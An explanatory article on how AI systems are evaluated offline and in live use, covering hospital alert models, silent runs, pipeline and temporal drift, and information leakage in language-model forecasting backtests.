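# Evaluating AI systems in live use and testing them on past data

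## What separates a test on past data from an evaluation of a live system?

People who build or buy AI systems evaluate them in two ways. In offline testing, they run a system on existing data and compare its output with what happened in those cases. In online, or live, evaluation, they run it where people use it and measure the results there. Medicine, online products and language-model development rely on both. The two methods often give different results for the same system. A model that ranks stored patient records well may rank next month's patients less well, and even if it ranks them equally well, using it may not improve their outcomes.

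Hospital alert software is a simple example. It turns each patient's electronic record into a risk score and notifies staff when the score crosses a threshold, giving them early notice of ward patients who are about to get much worse. One alert, the Epic Deterioration Index, recalculates its scores every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. Another, eCARTv5, has a fuller published record. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals, as described in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. It uses 97 variables to estimate the chance that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

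Testing a chat assistant with millions of users is very different, because its input is whatever people type, its output is free text, and there is rarely a single right reply.

To test either system offline, developers set aside *held-out data*, existing examples that they keep out of training and use only for testing. Each example needs a *label*, the correct answer or outcome they compare the output with. For eCARTv5, the label comes from the hospital record, which shows whether the patient died on the ward or went to intensive care in the 24 hours after the score. For a chat assistant, somebody has to create the label. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the assistant Claude, describes three kinds of grader: code checking for a specific result, a second language model applying a written rubric, and human reviewers. Graders can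 be badly wrong. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive software wrapper around the model, the score was 95%.

When a model outputs a probability, evaluators mainly look at its discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5. eCARTv5 reached 0.834 on stored records from 21 hospitals that had supplied no training data. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed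 frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% deteriorate. A model can have one property without the other. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model makes its predictions too low but doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. Churpek and colleagues found that eCARTv5 was well calibrated at low scores, but that patients with high scores deteriorated more often than it predicted.

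Ward staff will care more about the share of alerts that turn out to be right than about the AUROC. About one in eleven scores (9.0%) above the lower of eCARTv5's two alert thresholds preceded a deterioration within 24 hours. The share can be this low even with an AUROC of 0.834 because deterioration is rare.

### Prospective and live are separate properties

An evaluation is *retrospective* if the outcomes had already occurred when the evaluators designed it. It is *prospective* if the evaluators fix the model and the measurement plan before the outcomes occur, or before they see them. It is *live* if people use or act on the system's output while the evaluation runs. An evaluation can be either prospective or live without being both.

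| | Nobody acts on the output | People act on the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan made after the outcomes were known** | Held-out test: score last year's patient records, or grade replies to a stored set of questions | Later analysis of deployment logs: look back at a year of alerts and what became of the patients |
| **Plan fixed before the outcomes were known** | Silent run: score today's patients but hide the scores from staff | Randomised trial in use: send alerts for some patients or wards, chosen at random, and not for others |

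Evaluators who plan their analysis after seeing the outcomes can pick the metric, threshold or exclusions that make the model look better, often without meaning to. When people act on the model's output, they can also change the outcomes that get recorded. If a nurse responds to an alert and prevents the patient from deteriorating, the log shows a high score followed by no deterioration, and a simple tally would count the alert as a false alarm.

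The silent run shows most clearly that an evaluation can be prospective without being live. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as prospective, non-interventional testing in the intended clinical setting, and identified 75 examples from 2015 to 2025 under many different names ("shadow mode" is a common one outside medicine). Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) describe a typical case in *Mind the Performance Gap*. For almost a year, their model calculated a daily risk of a hospital-acquired gut infection for inpatients at the University of Michigan, covering 26,864 hospital stays, and no care team could see the scores. The AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on stored records from the year before. The evaluation was prospective and used real inputs, but it was not live because the scores could not affect anyone's care.

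In the opposite combination, live but retrospective, a hospital installs an alert first and asks later whether it helped. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) treats a deployed sepsis alert this way and argues that recomputing the model's predictive performance is not enough to answer that question. One project can also move from one combination to another. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* reports a study on eight general wards that included both prospective validation of an algorithm and a randomised trial of its alerts.

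### Three quantities that evaluators estimate

Much of the confusion about offline and live results comes from comparing numbers that estimate different things. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for its label, and *s* for the score of one output against one label. A held-out test gives the average performance on a fixed dataset of *n* cases:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(f(x_i), y_i)$$

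(The AUROC averages over pairs of cases instead of single cases, but the logic is the same.) Anyone deciding whether to install the system wants its performance on future inputs, the expected score over the cases *Q* that will arrive at the place of use:

$$S_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,s(f(x), y)\,]$$

And anyone who has to justify the system wants the difference in outcomes with and without it, where *Y*(1) is a patient's or user's outcome if the system is in use and *Y*(0) the outcome if it is not:

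$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

Performance on a dataset is a good guide to future performance only to the extent that the stored cases resemble the future ones. A change in the mix of cases can be enough to make it a poor guide. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of evaluation methods for diagnostic AI, describes a test on 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a heart disorder. The test catches 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 100 of the other 800, so 61.5% of its positive results are right. If only 35 of the 1,000 people had the disorder, a test with the same error rates would catch 28 and wrongly flag about 121, so only 19% of its positive results would be right.

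A model's overall score depends partly on which patients are in the dataset. In the eCARTv5 results, overall AUROC fell from 0.834 on stored records to 0.828 in the prospective phase. Within the three health systems, it went from 0.861 to 0.855, from 0.872 to 0.873, and from 0.807 to 0.817. Only the first health system got worse, and it supplied just 4% of the prospective admissions. The overall score most likely fell because the health system with the lowest scores supplied 53% of admissions in the stored data and 80% in the prospective phase.

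A test on past data is even further removed from measuring the effect of using the system. The formula for Δ doesn't include the scoring function *s*, and the model affects Δ only through what people do differently because of its output. Suppose 35 of 1,000 admissions end in deterioration, which is roughly the rate in the prospective eCARTv5 cohort. The other numbers in this example are invented. The alert flags 25 of the 35 in time, but staff had already noticed 15 of those, so only 10 of the warnings are new to them. They change treatment for 5 of these patients, and the change saves 1. If the later proportions stayed the same, a perfect model that flagged all 35 would save 1.4. With the original model, getting staff to respond to all 10 new warnings would save 2. False alarms could lower the total if they take staff away from sicker patients.

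Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a tool with perfect predictions changes nothing if decision-makers ignore it, while a weak predictor might still help by prompting closer oversight. In a large pilot they cite, randomly chosen caseworkers were given access to a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, but they largely ignored it.

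Hospital trials of alert systems have had mixed results. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital, researchers sent alerts from a validated deterioration algorithm to a rapid response team for some patients and hid them for others, at random. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* reports that 17.8% of patients with alerts and 18.2% of those without then went to intensive care. The trial had only 571 patients, and a rough calculation suggests it could not have ruled out a true difference of six percentage points either way, so it is weak evidence that the alerts did nothing. It more strongly suggests that validating the algorithm had not settled whether its alerts would help patients. A much larger trial, of the CONCERN alert, had better results. CONCERN is a machine-learning system that uses patterns in nurses' documentation, according to Columbia University's *Nurses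 and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a trial covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the alert and 0.95% in units without it, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

Δ is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the alert. Random assignment solves this by making the two groups alike on average. Without it, evaluators need another comparison, often the period before the system arrived. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 hospitals introduced the Epic index, according to Healthcare Innovation. That is a drop of about 24% in the unadjusted odds of death. The risk-adjusted reduction was 18%, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less sick to begin with. Adjustment can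 only account for recorded differences, and other things may have changed in those hospitals over the same period.

A silent run cannot estimate Δ, even if the model predicts well. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an example from outside medicine, in which a model listed the 100 people most at risk of homelessness in September 2022 while the existing process went on deciding who got rental assistance. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. This is evidence about the model's predictions, but it doesn't show whether rental assistance would have kept those 22 people housed. The researchers planned a randomised trial to find out.

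The same gap exists for a chat assistant. Offline, a developer can measure how often a judge prefers the new version's replies, but the effect in live use is whether more people get done what they came to do. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a support agent whose large wins with the judge stop leading to more resolved cases.

### The usual order of designs

Developers tend to work through a familiar sequence of designs, from the cheapest to the most demanding.

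1. **Random split.** Testing on a randomly chosen part of the dataset shows whether the model has learned a pattern or has merely memorised its training examples.
2. **Chronological split.** Training on older records and testing on newer ones adds a first check on *temporal drift*, change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them.
3. **External site.** Records from a hospital that supplied no training data add evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to one place's patients and habits.
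4. **Silent run.** Running on live inputs adds the real data feed, and with it any *pipeline shift*, a difference between stored and live data caused by how and when the data are extracted.
5. **Randomised trial.** Random assignment adds a fair comparison group, and so an estimate of the effect of use; for a chat assistant the usual form is the *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two versions.
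6. **Continuing monitoring.** Measurement after rollout adds evidence on whether performance and benefit last as patients, staff and software change.

Versions of this list differ in detail. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a sequence of tests for models that help choose heart-rhythm drugs. It combines the chronological and external tests and adds early clinical studies, which cover human factors, between the silent run and the randomised trial.

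Each step can catch a failure that the earlier ones missed. Liu and colleagues cite figures from outside researchers who validated the Epic Sepsis Model when it was already in wide use. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and produced alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a model whose AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50, no better than chance, in its first silent run. After the developers fixed the problems, it reached 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

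Few products reach the later steps. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Churpek and colleagues' results supported FDA clearance of eCARTv5, but they left its effect on patients to a later implementation study. They acknowledge that high discrimination may not improve outcomes, because the alert has to prompt life-saving action and the deterioration has to be preventable.

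### Why offline tests remain necessary

Offline testing still does some jobs better than live trials. The main advantages Anthropic lists for language-model products are that developers can repeat an automated test exactly, run it on every code change, and do so without affecting users. An A/B test needs days or weeks of traffic to reach a clear result, and it covers only the changes that a company is willing to release to users. A useful offline suite can start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures.

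Stored data also allow comparisons that would be hard to run on a ward. Churpek and colleagues computed eCARTv5 and three rival scores at the same 133 million moments in the same patients' records, so differences between patients could not explain the differences between scores. The larger volume of data also makes it easier to study small groups of patients. The stored records included 2,496 admissions of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, enough for a usable separate estimate, compared with 224 in the prospective phase.

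Some failures should be found offline first. When the infant-kidney model fell to chance in its silent run, the patients differed from those in the earlier data in age distribution, proportion of left and right kidneys, and image format. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) remark in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing the two populations beforehand could have saved time and resources. They argue for the causal view of medical AI, which judges a system by its effect on patients, but they still want developers to learn as much as possible from existing data before a trial, because trials are expensive. One method they recommend is off-policy evaluation, which uses logs from an old way of making decisions to estimate how a new one would have done. This method tries to estimate Δ offline, and it depends on assumptions that may not hold.

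Finally, developers can use an offline test to study rare situations. When Anthropic's engineers added web search to Claude, they wrote some test questions that called for a search and others that did not, because an assistant that searches for everything would do well on a test with only the first kind. They also use a second language model to play the user in long adversarial conversations. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 real conversations would take a long time to study in live traffic, and each instance would involve a real person. Developers can put a thousand such conversations in a test suite in less than a day. But because they choose the mix of conversations, a 5% failure rate on that suite is not an estimate of how often users will encounter the failure.

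## What can stored records contain that a live system cannot see?

Hospital staff keep editing a patient's record after the events it describes. They enter measurements late, correct mistakes and change the planned end dates of drugs. A live alert can use only what the record contains when it calculates a score. An offline test usually uses the finished version, so it can give the model information that the alert would not have had.

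Suppose a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure at 2 pm, types it in at 4:30 and marks it as a 2 pm reading. The alert's 3 pm score cannot use that reading, but a researcher who later reconstructs the score from everything timed before 3 pm will include it. The mistake is easy to make because the record shows when the reading was taken, while a fair test must be based on when it reached the system.

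Ötles and colleagues, whose infection model ran silently at the University of Michigan, describe several changes of this kind. The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result itself. The name of a result can change when a first finding leads to more testing. A patient's recorded home county or body mass index can change during a stay as staff collect better information. Most of these edits happen within 30 days of discharge, so a test on last year's admissions uses records that have mostly stopped changing.

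Stored and live data also travel by different routes. At Michigan, a nightly job copied most data from the live record into one database, and a second job moved them to a research warehouse. This took between a day and a week, which was too slow for daily risk scores, so the team built a faster route with a delay of less than eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift. Because the two routes use separate software, they can produce different values even for facts that nobody has edited. For example, the same ward locations came out of the two routes with different codes. Late edits and mismatched software both produce pipeline shift, which Ötles and colleagues call infrastructure shift.

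### One infection model on three datasets

The Michigan model's AUROC was 0.011 lower in its silent run in 2020–21 than on stored records from 2019–20. The drop could be due to the different year or the different data route. To separate the two, the team extracted the silent run's hospital stays from the warehouse after the run ended and tested the unchanged model on this later version of the records.

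| Admissions | Data route | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| 2020–21 | Research warehouse, re-extracted | 0.783 | 0.186 |

Write *A*<sub>old</sub> for the AUROC on the earlier year's stored data, *A*<sub>live</sub> for the silent run and *A*<sub>re</sub> for the re-extracted data. Adding and subtracting *A*<sub>re</sub> splits the gap in two:

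$$A_{old} - A_{live} = \underbrace{(A_{old} - A_{re})}_{\text{time}} + \underbrace{(A_{re} - A_{live})}_{\text{pipeline}}$$

$$0.011 = -0.005 + 0.016$$

The first bracket compares two years of patients using data from the same route, while the second compares two routes for the same patients. The time part is negative because the model ranked the new year's patients slightly better than the old year's when both sets of records came from the warehouse. On these figures, the pipeline accounts for slightly more than the whole drop.

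The figures are imprecise, though, because only 188 of the patients in the silent run developed the infection. The 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and neither the gap nor the part attributed to the pipeline was statistically significant. The study is better evidence that the two causes can be separated than of how large either one is.

The Brier score gives a different answer. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

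$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.023 between the two years of warehouse data and by 0.003 between the two routes, so time accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total change. The confidence interval for the total change excludes zero.

Time could matter this much for one measure and not for the other because the Brier score depends on how high the model's outputs are, while the other measure depends on how they rank patients. All three Brier scores are very poor for such a rare infection. Predicting 0.7% for every patient in the silent run would have scored about 0.007. The model's outputs were therefore much too high to read as probabilities, and the team pushed them up further by using each patient's highest daily score. Since more than 99% of patients never got the infection, the Brier score here is close to the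 average squared output for uninfected patients. Its rise mostly means that outputs went up in general, which can happen without much change in the ranking.

Ötles and colleagues also looked for the inputs responsible for the pipeline part. Using data from the first half of the silent run, they replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse values for the same patients and days, then recalculated the AUROC. Replacing past medication records raised it from 0.769 to 0.787, by far the largest change. Replacing current medications raised it by 0.005 and ward locations by 0.003, while replacing vital signs lowered it by 0.003.

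Past medications mattered most, even though the patients had taken them before the current stay. The live route still had to assemble each 90-day history from two sources, one of which supplied recent data that had not yet reached the warehouse. It also relied on codes to identify earlier inpatient stays, and staff can revise those codes.

Counting mismatched inputs would have been a poor guide to how much the risk scores changed. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two routes at least once, yet the risk scores had a correlation of 0.9. The scores differed by more than 0.5 in only 46 hospital stays. In 41 of these, the live feed had failed on many days of the stay, and an ordinary test on warehouse data would not include such failures.

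A Stanford project found larger drops. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software for running researchers' models inside a hospital's record system. The team tried it on 12 models that predict, when a clinician orders a blood test, whether the result will be abnormal. In a silent run of about five weeks, all 12 had a lower AUROC than on stored data. The drops ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium, with a median of 0.05.

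Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes but did not separate their effects: drift, data that looked available in the warehouse but were not available live, and imperfect matching between the two sources. The stored test orders dated from 2015 to 2021 and the silent run from early 2023, so drift had time to affect the results. Re-extracting the data for the silent-run weeks from the warehouse would have helped to distinguish drift from the other two causes. The 12 drops are also less independent than they look, because the models shared a hospital, a data feed and many patients.

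### A sepsis score that partly follows the doctors

Information can reach a live system promptly and still arrive too late to be useful. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score from Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. If an evaluation counts risk scores from after that order, it credits the model for warnings based partly on the doctor's own suspicion.

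Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan, found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how sepsis was labelled. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition instead.

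Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold in a "hypothetical" configuration and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes Epic's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Michigan's hospital also used the same threshold for its real alerts, so it was not purely hypothetical. The 183 patients were about 7% of the sepsis cases in the study. Finding them could have been valuable, but staff would have had to deal with many false alarms to do so.

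The 2021 result left open how much the model was learning from doctors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the highest risk score from each stay and repeated the calculation with three cut-off times.

| Risk scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
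|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians had recognised it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row depends on what counts as recognition. Nobody asked the doctors when they first suspected sepsis, so Kamran and colleagues dated recognition from the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate can rise when organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. This definition is broad and probably dates recognition too early for some patients, since doctors also order these things for other reasons. Under narrower definitions the model did somewhat better but was still close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 for scores from before a blood culture order and 0.55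 for scores from before an order for antibiotics or fluids.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is partly due to the earlier cut-off, which leaves the model less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders by the time of recognition and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the comparison model is a fair guide, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from predicting earlier, and the rest from its reliance on clinicians' orders.

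Using the highest score from each stay may also have lowered the result. A patient followed until discharge has more chances to get a high score than one whose scores stop counting at the first blood test. This could help explain why the AUROC was below 0.5.

Epic replied to the 2024 study that other organisations had found benefits from using the same model in clinical care. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that these included antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. These claims concern the effect of using the model, so they don't directly contradict an AUROC of 0.47. For example, an alert could speed up treatment for a patient whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, so the benefit is also uncertain.

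Epic's second version seems to have largely fixed the problem. It is a different kind of model, trained on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Moving the cut-off to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03.

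In the first hour of a visit, the new version's scores are still unreliable until a blood count comes back, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

A similar problem arises when researchers test how well language models predict world events. The most reliable test is to ask about the future, wait, and score the answers, but this can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use a *backtest*, in which they ask the model to predict an outcome that is now known, as if from an earlier date. A model can do very well on such a test if it has already been given information about the outcome. This is an example of *leakage*, which occurs when a model being tested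 receives information that would not have been available at the time of a real prediction.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest because its answer is known, the answer must be no. In one widely cited dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that revealed the answer. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

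Search results are a larger source of leakage. Many forecasting systems look up news before answering, and researchers try to exclude later pages with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, setting the cut-off to the day each question opened. Google still returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the pages, and it agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample.

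The leaks had ordinary causes, such as later edits to old pages. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter let through a missile database from 2017 whose editors had kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing recent but whose list of related stories included a launch in December 2023. Checking the dates printed on pages would not have caught every leak, because one page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included Finland's joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an answer, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict runs to 2025 and includes no war.

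El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. With pages free of later information, its Brier score was 0.242, practically the same as its score without any pages (0.244) and only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With pages that leaked strongly, the score improved to 0.108. This comparison shows how much a bad leak can help, but it doesn't estimate the effect in an average backtest, because the researchers picked questions with at least one page that gave away the answer and then gave the model only the leaking pages.

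Removing pages with later information doesn't fully solve the problem, because search engines use later data to rank old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The model may also have learned the answer in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model as guidance for users, but it does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Telling a model to disregard everything after a certain date is also unreliable. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because models cannot reliably date their own knowledge.

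Researchers commonly check for memorised answers by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and suspect memorisation if it does much better on the earlier ones. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found a serious flaw in this reasoning. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. Even a model that has memorised no answers knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and that knowledge goes stale.

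The before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effects of leakage and recency, much as the first Michigan comparison mixed the effects of the pipeline and the passage of time. Zhang and Stadie prove that collecting more scores of the same kind cannot separate leakage from recency. Researchers need an outside reference, such as a comparable model that has not been exposed to the answers.

They also show why a small leak can distort a test so much. Suppose a model's honest forecast would be *h*, the outcome is *y*, and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome:

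$$p = (1-w)h + wy \quad\Rightarrow\quad (p-y)^2 = (1-w)^2(h-y)^2$$

If *w* is 0.5, the squared error falls to a quarter of its honest value, so a model that is only half influenced by the answer gets three quarters of the improvement it would get from using the answer fully. The improvement is also largest on questions where the honest forecast would have been furthest off, and those questions should best show a forecaster's limits.

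Zhang and Stadie created a known leak to test their methods on by training two copies of an open model on nearly identical text. The first copy's text included news-style documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the second copy's text included the same documents with the outcomes removed. A single document about a question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The score did not improve on questions with no added documents.

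Among commercial models, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear sign of leakage. When its backtested forecasts were compared with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time, its relative advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Gradual loss of recency would not explain such a sudden change. Three other models showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs, but those tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. Effects of that size are large, given that always answering 50% scores 0.25.

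### Keeping later information out

The most direct remedy is to save the data the system had at the time. The Stanford software stores every prediction with its inputs and a timestamp, then adds the outcome when it becomes known. Researchers can test a new model on those saved inputs, including their gaps and errors, as long as the new model doesn't need data that the old one did not collect. Ötles and colleagues would like hospital databases to go further and keep a record of their full contents at every past moment, as Netflix did for the data behind its models.

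For forecasting tests, researchers can save copies of web pages before a question resolves and let the model search only those. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, built such a system, but it used live Google results to rank the saved pages, so later knowledge could affect which ones the model read. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a simple word-matching search or an older ranking model instead, and accept that the results may be much worse.

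If nobody has saved snapshots, developers can still measure the problem by re-extracting the data after a model has run live. Re-extraction also helps them decide what to fix. The Michigan team could correct the mismatched ward codes by using the same processing code on both routes. Late edits were harder to fix, so the team switched from medication orders, which doctors often cancel or change, to records of the drugs that patients had actually received. Those records arrive later, but they are more stable, so the inputs would look the same in testing and in use.

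Asking questions whose answers do not yet exist prevents the outcome from leaking through training data, search results or question selection. Two public forecasting benchmarks, ForecastBench and FutureX, work this way, as does a silent run of a hospital alert. Evaluators have to wait for the outcomes, but the forecasts remain useful afterwards. For example, Zhang and Stadie used real-time forecasts from ForecastBench's archive to check GPT-5.5.

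Researchers who cannot wait can avoid the Queen Elizabeth problem by using only questions for which they could have verified every possible answer by the test date. Neither waiting nor restricting the questions this way stops a model from copying other people's predictions. Many benchmark questions come from sites where people have been publishing forecasts for months, so a model that matches the human forecasters may have read their forecasts.

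## How does an offline result change as time passes?

A test with no leakage can still be a poor guide to next year's performance, because its data come from a period that has ended. Hospitals later admit different patients, adopt new treatments and change how they record things, so a model's results can change even if nobody alters the model. The effect depends on whether the inputs, the frequency of the outcome or the relation between inputs and outcome has drifted.

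### What can drift

Write *X* for a patient's inputs and *Y* for the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the patient deteriorates. Their joint distribution can be split in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

Suppose a ward starts taking sicker patients, but a patient with any given set of measurements is as likely to deteriorate as before. The inputs have drifted while their relation to the outcome has not, which statisticians call *covariate shift*:

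$$P_{new}(X) \neq P_{old}(X), \qquad P_{new}(Y\mid X) = P_{old}(Y\mid X)$$

A model that gives every patient the correct risk stays calibrated under this kind of drift, but its AUROC can change a lot. For example, suppose half the patients have a 2% risk and half have an 18% risk, and the model predicts both correctly. Its AUROC is 0.72. If the high-risk group grows to 90% of patients, the AUROC falls to 0.55 even though every predicted risk is still correct, because most comparisons are now between patients with the same score. Real models are less accurate for kinds of patients that were rare in their training data, so an influx of these patients can also worsen calibration.

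The outcome can also become more or less common while the patients who have it, and those who don't, look the same as before. This is *label shift*:

$$P_{new}(Y) \neq P_{old}(Y), \qquad P_{new}(X\mid Y) = P_{old}(X\mid Y)$$

AUROC compares a random positive case with a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Label shift therefore leaves AUROC unchanged, but it makes calibration worse. Suppose 10% of patients used to deteriorate and now 5% do. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 used to deteriorate and 900 did not. If the model was well calibrated and gave 100 of these patients a risk of 20%, then 20 of them deteriorated and 80 did not. Now 50 out of 1,000 patients deteriorate and 950 don't. The same shares of each group still get a score of 20%, which makes 10 patients who deteriorate and about 84 who don't. Their correct risk is now 10 out of 94, or about 10.6%.

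In general, if *p* is the old risk and π the prevalence, the new risk *p*′ follows from the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi_{new}/(1-\pi_{new})}{\pi_{old}/(1-\pi_{old})} = 0.25 \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.10/0.90} \approx 0.118$$

The multiplier is the same for every patient, so someone who knows the new prevalence can correct all the predictions at once.

No such shortcut exists if the relation between inputs and outcome changes in some other way, as it does in *concept drift*:

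$$P_{new}(Y\mid X) \neq P_{old}(Y\mid X)$$

A new treatment might greatly reduce the risk for one group of high-risk patients. The model would then overestimate their risk, and it would also rank them wrongly if their risk fell below that of patients with lower scores. A chat assistant has the same problem when an election changes the right answer to a question. The stored answer key also goes out of date, so an offline test could mark an outdated answer as correct.

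Label shift also changes *P*(*Y*|*X*), but it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. In the example, a risk of 20% became 10.6%. In a real hospital, several kinds of drift usually happen together.

### Random and chronological splits

A random split puts records from every month into both the training set and the test set. The model therefore learns from other patients who came in the same weeks as the test patients, when the hospital had the same equipment and recording habits. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, using data recorded every second on a Canadian coast guard ship. With a random split, the training set contained readings taken within moments of nearly every test reading, so the models only had to fill small gaps between readings.

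A chronological split avoids this and usually gives a lower score, though the difference varies widely. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared random and chronological splits using training sets of equal size, because chronological tests often leave less training data, which alone can lower the score. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, the random split raised the AUROC by 0.023 on average, but it gave a higher score on only 8 of them. On 92 datasets of currency prices, which served as a check because they should contain no lasting pattern, the average difference was −0.006. Dataset size also mattered. In credit card fraud data, the random split added 0.12 to the AUROC in a sample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 in the full set of 284,000.

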